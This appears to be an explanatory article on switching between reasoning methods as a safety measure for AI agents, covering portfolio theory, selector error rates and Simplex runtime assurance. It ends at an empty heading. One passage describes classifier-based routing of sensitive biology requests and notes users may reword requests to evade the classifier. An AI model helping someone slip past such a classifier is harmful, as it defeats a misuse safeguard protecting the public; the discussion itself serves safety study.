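# Switching among approximate reasoning strategies as a safety mechanism for AI agents

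## What it means for an agent to switch reasoning methods

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action. To pick well, it must predict the results of its actions, and every practical method of doing this gives up some accuracy to be fast or inexpensive enough to use. Some agents therefore have several methods and switch between them from case to case. Designers mostly do this to save time or money, but they can also do it for safety, hoping that one method will handle the cases in which another would cause harm.

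*Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) gives the example of a robot traveling along a sidewalk next to a street. The robot slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Suppose it saves computing time by planning as though it never slides. If it then slides into the street, it has no plan for being there and has to stop in traffic to make one.

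### How a planning shortcut becomes a hazard

The planner is the part of the agent that works out what to do. Its product is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state the agent may find itself in. To compute a policy the planner needs a model, which lists the possible outcomes of every action and their probabilities. In the problems that Saisubramanian and Zilberstein study, the agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, and the best achievable cost $V(s)$ from a state $s$ satisfies

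$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

Here $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The planner adds the cost of each action to the expected cost of what follows, and chooses the action with the lowest total.

Solving this exactly is often too slow. The work grows at a manageable rate with the number of states, but the number of states doubles with every extra yes-or-no fact the agent must track. Twenty facts give about a million states, and forty give about a trillion. A reduced model reduces the work by leaving out some possible outcomes. The crudest kind keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, so the planner has far fewer states to consider.

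Suppose a stretch of sidewalk takes the robot one minute at high speed and two at low speed, and a slide into the street is as bad as losing thirty minutes. With the full model, which includes every outcome the designers know of, the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 4 minutes at high speed and 2 + 0.02 × 30 = 2.6 minutes at low speed, so the robot goes slowly. If the model omits the slide, the robot compares only one minute with two, and it speeds up. This makes a slide five times as likely, and the robot has no planned action if it ends up in the street.

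Saisubramanian and Zilberstein focus on situations where the agent has no planned action. They count a state as a negative side effect of the reduced model if an action can actually lead to it, the reduced model leaves it out, and a person has marked it as unsafe for stopping to plan. One of their examples is a self-driving car that misses a turn and has to replan in the middle of an intersection. The definition depends on people marking the right states, and a danger that nobody thought of is missing from the full model too.

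### Choosing between methods

Their remedy is to plan with the full model where the robot has an appreciable chance of reaching a dangerous state, and with the reduced model everywhere else. The set of methods from which an agent can choose is its portfolio. The selector is the rule or learned component that decides which member handles a case, and the fallback is the member that takes over when the selector flags the usual one as unsafe or unreliable. For the robot, the fallback is the full model. (Usage varies. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Algorithm Selection*, would keep "portfolio" for algorithms that run side by side on the same problem, while Saisubramanian and Zilberstein use it for any set from which a selector picks.)

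The timing of the switch matters as much as the quality of the fallback. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein point out that the detailed model belongs in the states that lead up to dangerous ones, and that bringing it in at the dangerous states themselves does not solve the problem. If a robot switches to careful planning only once it is in the road, it is already in danger while it plans. The selector therefore has to predict dangerous states and switch before the agent reaches them.

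A selector can make two kinds of error. It misses a hazard when it leaves a dangerous case with the usual method, and it raises a false alarm when it sends a harmless case to the fallback. Suppose a robot travels 1,000 stretches of sidewalk, 100 of which run beside a street. The reduced model always leads it to go fast, and the full model always leads it to go slowly beside a street. The robot then slides into the road about 10 times with the reduced model and about twice with the full model. With a selector that recognises 80 of the 100 dangerous stretches, the expected number of slides is 80 × 0.02 + 20 × 0.1 = 3.6, and more than half of them come from the 20 missed hazards. If the selector also sends 90 of the 900 harmless stretches to the full model, those false alarms add planning time but no slides.

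Switching cuts the harm by almost two thirds compared with one member of the portfolio but nearly doubles it compared with the other. Any claim that switching reduces harm therefore needs a stated baseline, and the literature on choosing algorithms offers two. The single best is the member that does best on average when used for every case. The per-case best, also called the oracle or the virtual best solver, is an imaginary selector that picks the right member every time. Kerschke and colleagues measure a real selector by how much of the gap between these baselines it closes, and report figures from 25% to 96% for the leading selectors on hard search problems.

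The reduced model is the best single member when measured by planning time, and the full model is the best when measured by slides. No selector can beat the full model on slides in this example, because the full model is at least as safe on every stretch. Switching can only offer most of that safety with less planning time, which may still be decisive if the full model is too slow to use everywhere. Switching can be safer than every member only if different members are safest in different cases. Suppose going slowly were dangerous at a road crossing, where the lights may change before the robot is across. Each method would then have its own bad cases, and a good selector could avoid both kinds.

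A selector normally decides from a few quick measurements, such as the distance to the kerb, and its designers tune it on a sample of past cases. Kotthoff (2012) writes in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems* that there is little hope of finding even a good selector if the sample is unrepresentative. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a selector was tuned on and the cases it encounters in use. For example, a selector tuned in summer may treat a stretch three metres from the kerb as harmless and continue to do so when the sidewalk freezes.

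### Where the idea comes from, and two meanings of risk

The general problem goes back to the computer scientist John Rice. *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (Rice, 1975), a Purdue University technical report published more widely in 1976, set out the model that most later work follows. The model consists of a space of problems, a space of algorithms and a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem. The task is to find a mapping from problems to algorithms that gives high performance. Rice then added features of the problem, on which the mapping can depend, and acknowledged that finding good features was among the "most important, yet nebulous" parts of the process. Practical selectors took another two decades or more to appear.

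The word "portfolio" comes from finance. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) used economists' notions of risk to combine existing algorithms into programs preferable to any of their components. According to *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018), the method treats an algorithm's average performance as its reward and the variance of that performance as its risk. *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Gomes and Selman, 2013; a 1997 conference paper later put online) similarly defines a portfolio's risk as the standard deviation of the amount of computation it needs. The algorithms in that study always return a correct answer or show that none exists, so the worst outcome is a long wait.

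In safety work the word means something else. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk by how probable a harm is together with how severe it would be. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give a mathematical version of the probability half. They mark a set $\Phi$ of error states, such as a chemical plant at a pressure that may make it explode, and define the risk of following a policy $\pi$ from state $x$ as the chance of ever entering one:

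$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(\text{some later state } x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x)$$

One could instead attach a large penalty to the error states and combine everything into a single objective. Geibel and Wysotzki object that this hides how probable the error is, and that the loss of human lives should not be measured on the same scale as a plant's yield. They prefer to set a limit on $\rho$ and maximize performance within it. Their measure still treats all error states alike. A harm rate, the share of cases that end in a harmful outcome, can also account for severity if one weights the outcomes.

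A controller can carry no risk by the older definition, which measures the variance of its score, and still often break a safety limit. In one of Geibel and Wysotzki's tests, a controller sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. Its score depends on keeping the outflow close to 0.8, and the tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. A controller that sets the outflow to 0.8 at every step gets a perfect score in every run, so the variance of its score is zero. But with the inflows the paper assumes, the expected level climbs to 0.74 after four steps, and a calculation from the published spread of those inflows gives a roughly 30% chance that the actual level exceeds 0.75 at that step. Geibel and Wysotzki also tried a learning algorithm with an adjustable aversion to variable scores, and it learned this same controller almost regardless of the setting.

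The 1990s measure can also rank a safer robot as riskier. Suppose the reduced model plans each stretch of sidewalk in one second and the full model takes a minute. A robot that switches between them has less predictable planning times than a robot that uses only one. By the 1990s measure it is the riskiest of the three, although it slides into the street much less often than the robot that uses only the reduced model.

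The earlier results on algorithm portfolios concern delay. Portfolios can reduce the variance of running time, and Kotthoff notes that the models researchers built to predict algorithm performance dealt in practice only with running time. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein applied the idea to safety, citing algorithm portfolios as their inspiration and taking the notion of a negative side effect from work on AI safety by Amodei and colleagues (2016). They kept the portfolio and selector but sought to minimise negative side effects instead of running time, so their approach needed largely new evidence.

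### Three directions of switching

Safety designs also differ in the kind of method they switch to. The sidewalk robot switches to a more detailed one. Its usual planner is dangerous because its model leaves out a hazard, which the fallback's model is meant to include. The detailed method takes longer, and the design fails if the selector switches too late or if the detailed model also omits the hazard.

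Control engineers often switch in the other direction, to a simpler method whose behaviour they have verified. A learned controller may fly an aircraft more efficiently than any controller an engineer could write by hand, but be too complicated to prove much about. In the Simplex architecture, engineers pair it with a simple controller that performs worse but provably keeps the aircraft within certain limits if it takes over in time. The fallback is safer because people understand it. Most of the difficulty is in timing the switch, which has to happen while the simple controller can still recover the aircraft.

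With language models, the systems behind chatbots and many present-day agents, a company may switch to a less capable model because it is less capable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such an arrangement. Small automated classifiers watch for requests in sensitive areas of biology, and when one fires, the request passes from the company's model Fable 5 to Opus 5, which cannot give a malicious user as much help. Anthropic accepts false alarms as the price, on the ground that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. (A selector that assigns requests to language models is usually called a router.)

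Evidence for one of these designs is not automatically evidence for another. A simulation in which a more detailed model prevents accidents does not support the idea that a weaker model prevents misuse; if anything, the two designs rest on opposite assumptions about whether extra ability makes an agent safer. A proof that a plain controller keeps an aircraft level relies on equations of motion, and nobody has such equations for what a language model will write. A person who wants help with a pathogen may also reword the request until the classifier no longer flags it, whereas a patch of ice does not change to avoid detection. A missed-hazard rate measured on ordinary cases could therefore be about right for the robot and far too low for the chatbot.

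### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on whether switching reduces harm is of several sorts, and they answer different questions.

- Mathematics about portfolios gives the consequences of assumed error rates and of an assumed tendency to fail together. It cannot tell anyone whether a real set of methods fits the assumptions.
- Proofs about control systems offer the firmest guarantees. They hold for every case within their conditions, which typically include a correct model of the physics and a limit on sensor error.
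- Simulations allow a fair comparison, because researchers can run each method on the same cases hundreds of times and count the accidents. They contain only the hazards that someone built in.
- Measurements of shared errors show whether the members of a portfolio fail on the same cases. If they do, even a perfect selector has little to gain. If they do not, it remains to be seen whether a real selector can tell the cases apart.
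- Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, show how close a router comes to the per-case best. A good score for accuracy or price need not mean a low harm rate. Researchers can also attack a selector on purpose, which reveals how it breaks but not how often anyone will break it in use.
- Records from deployed services cover real users, including hostile ones. False alarms tend to come to light because people complain about them. A user who gets dangerous help has every reason to keep quiet, so missed hazards are much harder to count.
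- Case reports from vehicles and aircraft can establish that a particular failure happens and trace it step by step. They seldom give a rate, since the occasions on which a switch quietly prevented an accident rarely produce a report.

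## What portfolio mathematics shows about risk

Many algorithms for hard search problems make random choices, so the same algorithm may solve the same problem in a second on one run and in an hour on the next. Huberman and colleagues' method divides a processor's time among several such algorithms to make the wait shorter and more predictable. Much of the theory behind this method fails when it is applied to harm rather than waiting time, and why it fails shows what a selector has to do instead.

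### Dividing a processor between algorithms

Huberman and Lukose, in *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, a patent on the same method, consider two algorithms that always return a correct answer but take an unpredictable time. One gets a share $f_1$ of the processor and the other gets the remaining $f_2$. An algorithm that needs $t_1$ minutes with the processor to itself needs $t_1/f_1$ minutes with only a share of it. The program stops as soon as either algorithm finishes, so the total time is

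$$t = \min\left(\frac{t_1}{f_1},\ \frac{t_2}{f_2}\right)$$

Sharing a processor slows both algorithms, so it helps only if the faster of the two slowed runs tends to finish sooner than one run at full speed. Suppose an algorithm takes 1 minute with probability 0.8 and 100 minutes with probability 0.2. Alone, it averages 20.8 minutes with a standard deviation of 39.6. If two independent copies each get half the processor, the first result arrives in 2 minutes unless both copies are slow. That happens with probability 0.04, and the result then takes 200 minutes. The average falls to 9.9 minutes and the standard deviation to 38.8, but the worst case doubles. If the slow runs took only 3 minutes, sharing would raise the average from 1.4 minutes to 2.2. In this example, sharing lowers the average only if the slow runs last more than about nine minutes.

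Splitting processor time equally between copies of a program is seldom best. Huberman and Lukose tested their method on graph coloring, in which a program must give each of 100 linked points one of three colors so that no two linked points match. They ran one randomized search 10,000 times on a single graph and used the results to calculate how two copies should share a processor. The best split gave the second copy only 1.3% to 6% of the time. Because the search often finishes quickly, a small share is enough for a lucky second run to finish when the first is stuck. On twenty new graphs, giving the second copy 1.3% of the time improved speed by 22% on average and reduced the standard deviation by 10%.

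The range from 1.3% to 6% is what economists call an efficient frontier. Running time varies least at the lower end and has the lowest average at the upper end. In between, reducing the variance raises the average, and vice versa. *Quantum portfolios* (Maurer, Hogg and Huberman, 2001) describes a case where the two goals conflict sharply. A standard quantum search takes an almost fixed number of steps. Stopping it early and restarting whenever it fails cuts the average number of steps by 12%, but makes the number unpredictable. The paper notes that variance would matter more in a real-time application, while only the average may matter to someone who runs the search many times.

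These gains also depend on how often the algorithms are slow at the same time. Huberman and Lukose varied the correlation between two running times from 0.42 to −0.42, and both the average and the standard deviation of the best portfolios improved as the correlation fell. They also describe a simpler model, closer to finance, in which a portfolio's performance is the weighted average of its methods' performance and one method is twice as variable as the other. If the two methods are independent, giving the more variable one some of the work, but less than 40%, makes the portfolio less variable than the steadier method alone. This benefit disappears once the correlation reaches 0.5.

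### Heavy tails

The possible gain depends mostly on the very long runs. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019), a study of a randomized solver, calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a run lasting beyond time $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The exponential distribution is the dividing line because, if running times follow it exactly, two copies at half speed take as long on average as one at full speed.

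Suppose instead that the probability of a run lasting more than $t$ seconds is $1/t$ for every $t$ above 1. Half of the runs finish within two seconds, yet the average is infinite because extremely long runs are too frequent. If two independent copies run at half speed, the probability that both are still running after $t$ seconds is $(2/t)^2$, and the average time until one finishes is 4 seconds. A third copy raises the average to 4.5 seconds but reduces the standard deviation from infinity to 2.6 seconds. A designer would therefore use two copies to minimize the average time, but would add a third if predictability mattered more.

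*Counting-Based Search* (2014) explains that such distributions arise in practice because a search can enter a part of the problem that takes exponentially longer to explore than the rest. The usual remedy is to abandon the run after a set time and start again with new random choices. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that a well-chosen restart time lowers the expected running time for essentially every standard long-tailed distribution, including those with an infinite average. Huberman and Lukose apply the same idea to messages sent over a network. With the distribution they assume, the calculated average delivery time is about 23 units without restarts and about 12 if the sender tries again after 12.5 units.

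Restarts do not help with every problem. In the experiments in *Counting-Based Search*, they hurt every search method tried on one puzzle, the Market Split Problem. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) notes that running copies in parallel on ten processors can be more than ten times as fast as using one only if restarts help, but that a benefit from restarts does not guarantee such a speedup.

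### Which algorithms to combine

Gomes and Selman examined when a mixture of algorithms beats copies of a single one. Their test problem was to fill a 20-by-20 grid with 20 symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. They ran four versions of a search 10,000 times each and counted backtracks, the times the search had to undo a choice. One version was the most likely to finish within about five backtracks, while another started more slowly but did better on longer runs.

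They then calculated what would happen if $n_1$ processors ran the first version and $n_2$ ran the second. The portfolio is still searching after $x$ backtracks only if every one of its processors is, so for independent runs

$$P(X > x) = P(A_1 > x)^{n_1}\, P(A_2 > x)^{n_2}$$

With two processors, it was best to run the steadier version on both. With five, a mixture of two quick starters and three steady ones had a lower average than five steady ones, but slightly more variance. With twenty, running the quick starter on every processor gave both the lowest average and the lowest variance, because at least one of the twenty runs was very likely to finish quickly. These figures don't count the extra computation that more processors use. According to *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving*, Gomes and Selman's later journal article also found that the ideal mix depends on the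 number of processors.

For other versions of the puzzle, combining algorithms offered no benefit. When a fifth of the grid was already full, one algorithm did better at every point of the distribution. Gomes and Selman say such dominance was common in their tests, and they suspect this is why researchers on hard search problems had taken little interest in combining algorithms.

### Why the gains do not carry over to harm

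A portfolio of algorithms saves time because the formula for $t$ takes a minimum. The program keeps the first answer and discards the slower run, which is safe because both answers would have been correct. A robot cannot go down a sidewalk with both of its planners and keep the better trip. It can compute two plans before it moves, but it then needs a selector to judge which is safer. Without a selector, its harm rate is the average of its methods' harm rates, weighted by the share of cases each handles, so it cannot be lower than the harm rate of its safest method.

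The contrast is sharpest in a short proof by Maurer and colleagues. They compare picking one method at random and keeping it with picking again at random before every trial. If each method has an unknown probability of success $p$, the expected number of trials until one succeeds is $\langle 1/p \rangle$ when keeping one method and $1/\langle p \rangle$ when switching, where the angle brackets denote an average over methods. The first is always at least as large. With two methods that succeed 50% and 5% of the time, keeping one takes 11 trials on average and switching at random takes 3.6. Random switching helps here because a failed trial does no harm beyond the time lost.

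Suppose that one of two methods is harmless and the other causes an accident in 10% of cases, and nobody knows which is which. Over ten cases, the expected number of accidents is 0.5 whether the agent keeps one method or switches at random. The probability of at least one accident is 33% if it keeps one method and 40% if it switches. But switching makes the number of accidents less variable, so it lowers risk in the 1990s sense without changing the expected harm.

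The older theory applies directly in one situation, when lateness is itself the danger. If a vehicle using the heavy-tailed planner described above must have a plan within 20 seconds, one copy of the planner misses the deadline 5% of the time, two copies at half speed miss it 1% of the time, and three at a third of the speed miss it 0.3% of the time. With a 3-second deadline, however, two copies miss it more often than one does, 44% of the time against 33%.

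### Choosing one method for each case

To lower harm in general, an agent has to match methods to cases. In the formal version of the problem there is a set of cases $I$, a portfolio $\mathcal{P}$ and a cost $m(A, i)$ for using method $A$ on case $i$. The cost may be running time, error or harm. A selector $s$ assigns a method $s(i)$ to each case, and the aim is to minimize

$$m_s = \sum_{i \in I} m(s(i), i)$$

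The single best is the method $A$ with the lowest total $\sum_i m(A,i)$, and the per-case best has the total $\sum_i \min_A m(A,i)$. The share of the gap between them that a selector leaves open is

$$\hat{m}_s = \frac{m_s - m_{\text{per-case}}}{m_{\text{single}} - m_{\text{per-case}}}$$

A perfect selector scores 0, and one that does no better than the single best method scores 1. A selector that scores above 1 does worse than using that method for everything. Kerschke and colleagues report that leading selectors close 25% to 96% of the gap, which corresponds to scores between 0.75 and 0.04. A more recent selector for the travelling salesperson problem, described in *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026), closes about 73% of the gap in average cost.

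Selectors did less well in two public competitions than in the best published results. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018) describes how research groups submitted selectors for the same benchmarks, which the organizers scored on cases held back from training. On the 2017 benchmarks that measured running time, using the best algorithm for each case was on average 31.8 times as fast as always using the single best algorithm, with factors from 11 to 265 across benchmarks. (An algorithm that ran out of time was counted as having taken ten times the limit, which widens these gaps.) The best entries left about a third of the gap between the two open in 2015 and 38% in 2017, when the benchmarks were harder and more varied. On a benchmark with a factor of 31.8, a selector that leaves 38% of the gap open is about 2.5 times as fast as the single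 best algorithm.

Two of the eight entries in 2017 averaged scores above 2, which means they did worse than the single best algorithm by more than the gap between that algorithm and a perfect selector. Researchers in the field built both entries, and they had the training data and as much computing time as they wanted.

Three of the 2017 benchmarks measured the quality of answers, which is closer to measuring harm. On these, even the per-case best gave smaller improvements, by factors of 1.7, 1.04 and 1.02. The benchmark with the factor of 1.02 involved choosing a machine-learning method for a dataset, and six of the eight entries did about as well as the single best or worse than it. The competition's winner was also partly lucky. Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 different random seeds on one of the quality benchmarks and found that it had less than a 0.5% chance of doing as well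 as it did. With its median score on that benchmark, it would have come third.

They also warn that the per-case best is often too optimistic when the methods are random and the data contain only one run of each. Suppose two methods each cause an accident in 5% of cases, purely by chance. If each method runs once on every case, both will cause an accident in about 0.25% of cases, so the per-case best appears to have a harm rate of 0.25%. No selector could achieve that rate, because nothing about a case predicts which method will fail on it.

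### When a selector lowers the harm rate

Suppose 90% of an agent's cases are of a common kind and 10% are of a rare kind. Method A causes harm in 1% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones. Method B causes harm in 4% of the common cases and 2% of the rare ones. Always using A gives a harm rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, and always using B gives 3.8%, so A is the single best method. The per-case best, which uses A for common cases and B for rare ones, gives 1.1%.

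A real selector sends some share $r$ of the rare cases to B, and by mistake also some share $f$ of the common ones. Each rare case it moves lowers the chance of harm by 18 percentage points, and each common case raises it by 3. Its harm rate is therefore

$$2.9\% + 2.7\%\, f - 1.8\%\, r$$

This is lower than 2.9% only if $r$ is more than 1.5 times $f$. A selector with $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$ has a harm rate of 1.73% and closes 65% of the gap. One with $r = 0.5$ and $f = 0.4$ has a harm rate of 3.08%, which is worse than never switching, even though it is more likely to move a rare case than a common one. A selector that switches at random has $r = f$, so it always does worse than never switching.

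The better of these two selectors prevents two fifths of the harm, even though it picks the right method slightly less often than always using A does (89% of cases versus 90%). A choice matters in proportion to how much the methods differ on that case, a point Lindauer and colleagues also make about running time.

The arithmetic generalizes to any portfolio. Let $q$ be the share of cases that the selector moves away from method A, and $\bar{\Delta}$ the average change in the probability of harm on those cases. Then

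$$H_s - H_A = q\,\bar{\Delta}$$

The first selector moves 17% of all cases from A to B and lowers the probability of harm on them by an average of 6.9 percentage points, which reduces the overall probability by 1.17 points. The second moves 41% and raises the probability of harm on them by an average of 0.44 points, which increases the overall probability by 0.18 points. Cases that stay with A don't contribute to the change. If A and B tend to fail on the same cases, $\bar{\Delta}$ is close to zero and even a very accurate selector achieves little.

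The identity holds for any set of cases, as long as switching itself does no harm. A selector that takes too long to decide, or a handover that briefly leaves a vehicle without control, adds harm that the identity does not include. It is also hard to estimate $\bar{\Delta}$, because that requires knowing what A would have done on the cases that went to B, and a working system's records show only what B did in those cases.

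The break-even point depends on the mix of cases. If the rare kind made up 2% of cases instead of 10%, the first selector would have a harm rate of 1.386%, against 1.38% for always using A. It would still tell the two kinds apart equally well, but there would be too few rare cases for its gains on them to offset its mistakes on the common ones. B becomes safer than A when rare cases make up more than one in seven, and safer than the selector when they make up more than about 43%. Between roughly 2% and 43%, this selector is safer than either method alone.

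Severity has a similar effect. If a harm in a rare case is $w$ times as bad as one in a common case, the selector beats A when $r > 1.5f/w$. With $w = 5$ that is a very easy test, and even the second selector passes it. But A is no longer the method to beat, since B becomes the single best as soon as $w$ exceeds 1.5. To beat B, the share of rare cases that the selector misses has to satisfy

$$1 - r < \frac{1.5\,(1-f)}{w}$$

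The table gives the severity-weighted harm per 100 cases, counting a harm in a common case as 1.

| Severity of a rare-case harm | Always A | Always B | Selector with r = 0.8, f = 0.1 | Selector with r = 0.5, f = 0.4 | Per-case best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.73 | 3.08 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 3.97 | 7.48 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 5.6 | 6.77 | 12.98 | 2.9 |

When rare-case harms are ten times as bad, both selectors do much better than A, the usual method, but worse than always using B, the cautious one. With $f = 0.1$, a selector would have to catch more than 86.5% of the rare cases to beat always using B. The worse the rare harm, the harder it is for any switching scheme to beat B, and comparing the scheme only with A will hide this.

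### Why a larger portfolio can do worse

Adding a method to a portfolio can only improve the per-case best, so it is tempting to add many. The trouble is that designers choose the methods and tune the selector on a limited sample of cases, and with enough options some will look good on the sample by luck. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, worked out how serious this is. They bounded the generalization error, which is the difference between a selector's average performance on the sample and its expected performance on future cases. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the error is at most about

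$$H\sqrt{\frac{\bar{d} + \kappa \log t}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases in the sample, $\kappa$ is the number of methods in the portfolio, and $H$ is the largest possible value of the performance measure. The quantity $\bar{d}$ measures how flexibly the selector can sort cases into groups, and $t$ describes how complicated the methods' behavior is. When $\kappa$ dominates, doubling the number of methods requires doubling the number of cases to keep the same accuracy.

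They also proved that the error can be this large, up to logarithmic factors, even with a selector so simple that $\bar{d}$ contributes almost nothing. In their construction, the selector divides all cases into $\kappa$ fixed groups, so all of the overfitting comes from the designer's choice between two methods for each group. One method succeeds on a particular case in the group and the other fails, so the designer can match any pattern of successes and failures on $\kappa$ sample cases.

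Suppose a designer must choose between two methods for each of 50 groups of cases, and every method succeeds half the time at random. If the designer tests both methods on one case per group and keeps whichever succeeds, the portfolio will appear to succeed 75% of the time but will succeed on only 50% of new cases.

Balcan and colleagues observed the same pattern in an experiment with CPLEX, a commercial optimization program. They built portfolios from different settings of one of its parameters and trained selectors on simulated auctions, measuring how large a search each setting required. With 200,000 training problems, performance on new problems kept improving as the portfolio grew to ten settings, but it fell further behind performance on the training set. In a second test, with portfolios of up to twenty settings and training sets of 100 and 1,000 problems, performance on new problems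 eventually got worse as they added settings.

The theorem assumes that the methods differ only in one numerical parameter and that, as this parameter varies, performance on any given case stays constant except at a limited number of jumps ($t$ is the number of constant stretches). A set of different language models does not meet these assumptions. The matching lower bound is a worst case, so a particular portfolio may generalize much better. If the designers fix the methods without consulting the sample, the kind of overfitting in the construction cannot occur. The selector can still overfit, and the bounds on $\bar{d}$ that Balcan and colleagues give for common types of selector grow with the number of methods.

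The bound also provides little assurance about harm at realistic sample sizes. The two harm rates, 2.9% and 1.73%, differ by about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we again ignore constants and logarithms, a portfolio of ten methods needs about 100,000 cases to bring $\sqrt{\kappa/N}$ down to 0.01, just below that difference. A real selector might need far fewer cases, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

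The assumption most likely to fail in use is that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) tests what happens when it fails by training performance predictors on 23 mathematical functions and testing them on a 24th, leaving out each function in turn. In all 36 experimental conditions, the typical predictor did worse than always guessing the average. Adding transformed copies of the training problems did not solve this, nor did the other remedies the researchers tried.

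## What can be guaranteed about a switch

Engineers can sometimes prove that a selector never misses a hazard. The proof needs equations that predict what the machine will do next. Such equations exist for cars and aircraft. Statistical methods don't need them, but they limit only the average harm rate over many cases.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, certified fallback. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its decision module, which monitors the machine and hands control to the fallback when the machine is about to leave its safe region. This module is the selector, and it also needs to be certified.

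The selector has to do more than check that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller could stop it in time. The selector therefore has to keep the machine in recoverable states, meaning states from which the fallback can avoid an accident indefinitely. (The system that pulls an F-16 out of a dive when its pilot has passed out works on this principle, with the pilot as the main controller.)

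The safety proof is an induction over decision steps. Suppose the machine is in a recoverable state. The main controller proposes a command, and the selector predicts the state that would result. The selector allows the command if that state is recoverable and otherwise switches to the fallback. Because the current state is recoverable, the fallback's command leads to another recoverable state. Either way, the next state is recoverable, so the same reasoning applies again. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore never has an accident, however bad the main controller's commands are.

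Take a car that moves toward an obstacle at $v = 10$ m/s, with a selector that decides every $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds. The main controller proposes to accelerate at $a = 3$ m/s², and the fallback can brake at $b = 5$ m/s². If the selector allows the command, the car covers 1.015 m during the step and reaches 10.3 m/s, and it then needs 10.609 m to stop. The command is acceptable only if the clear distance is at least

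$$v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v + a\Delta)^2}{2b} = 11.62 \text{ m}$$

A selector that waits until only 10 m remain can switch too late, even though a car at 10 m/s can stop within 10 m if it brakes at once. With 11 m clear, the selector would allow the acceleration, and the car would hit the obstacle at about 2.5 m/s even if it braked fully from the next step on.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 m/s². The same command requires 18.70 m. With 12 m clear, the selector still approves it because its model uses 5 m/s², and the car hits the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s. Refusing the command would not have prevented the crash, since the car needs 16.7 m to stop from 10 m/s on this road. The selector should have intervened much earlier. The induction is still logically valid, but its premise that the fallback can stop the car is false.

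Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from that model. They suggest modeling a range of possible behaviors instead of one. A selector is safe on both wet and dry roads if it assumes braking of 3 m/s², but on a dry road it rejects the acceleration about 7 m earlier than necessary. The guarantee still fails if the road freezes.

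### Checking the fallback during operation

Certifying a fallback in advance is often the hardest part. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that engineers have no direct way to build a trusted fallback and selector when a machine's equations are nonlinear. Their design allows the fallback to be wrong. At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback extends it into a complete plan, such as steering to the side of the road and stopping. The selector simulates the plan and, if it would keep the machine safe forever, stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the selector carries out the next command from the last plan it stored.

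The induction is now over plans. The system starts with a safe plan, and the selector replaces it only with a plan that has passed the check. After the system executes the first command of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is still safe. The system therefore has a safe plan stored at every step, and engineers have to trust only the selector and its model of the machine.

A selector could meet this standard by rejecting every new plan, in which case a parked car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove in a second theorem that the main controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the selector accepts every safe plan. Real components only approximate these conditions, so the selector will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

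They tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots on a circle had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. They deliberately made the controllers unreliable by cutting their calculations short. With seven robots, the fallback once produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The selector rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the selector overrode the main controller 10 times. All twelve robots still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

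The other simulation used F-16 aircraft that start on a circle and fly toward its center. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most earlier analysis of that system covered only two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500-foot threshold for a near collision. With the selector and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course. With fifteen, the networks alone led to a collision, while the selector kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

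These were single encounters, and the selector predicted them with the same model that moved the simulated aircraft, so the results show little about what happens when the model is wrong. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also calculated every position the robots could reach given a limited sensor error or limited disturbances, which took about two milliseconds. Computing time could be a larger obstacle for the aircraft. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so for fifteen aircraft a single processor could simulate about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. If a check needs longer, the stored plan keeps the aircraft safe but replaces the main controller more often.

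### When switching itself does harm

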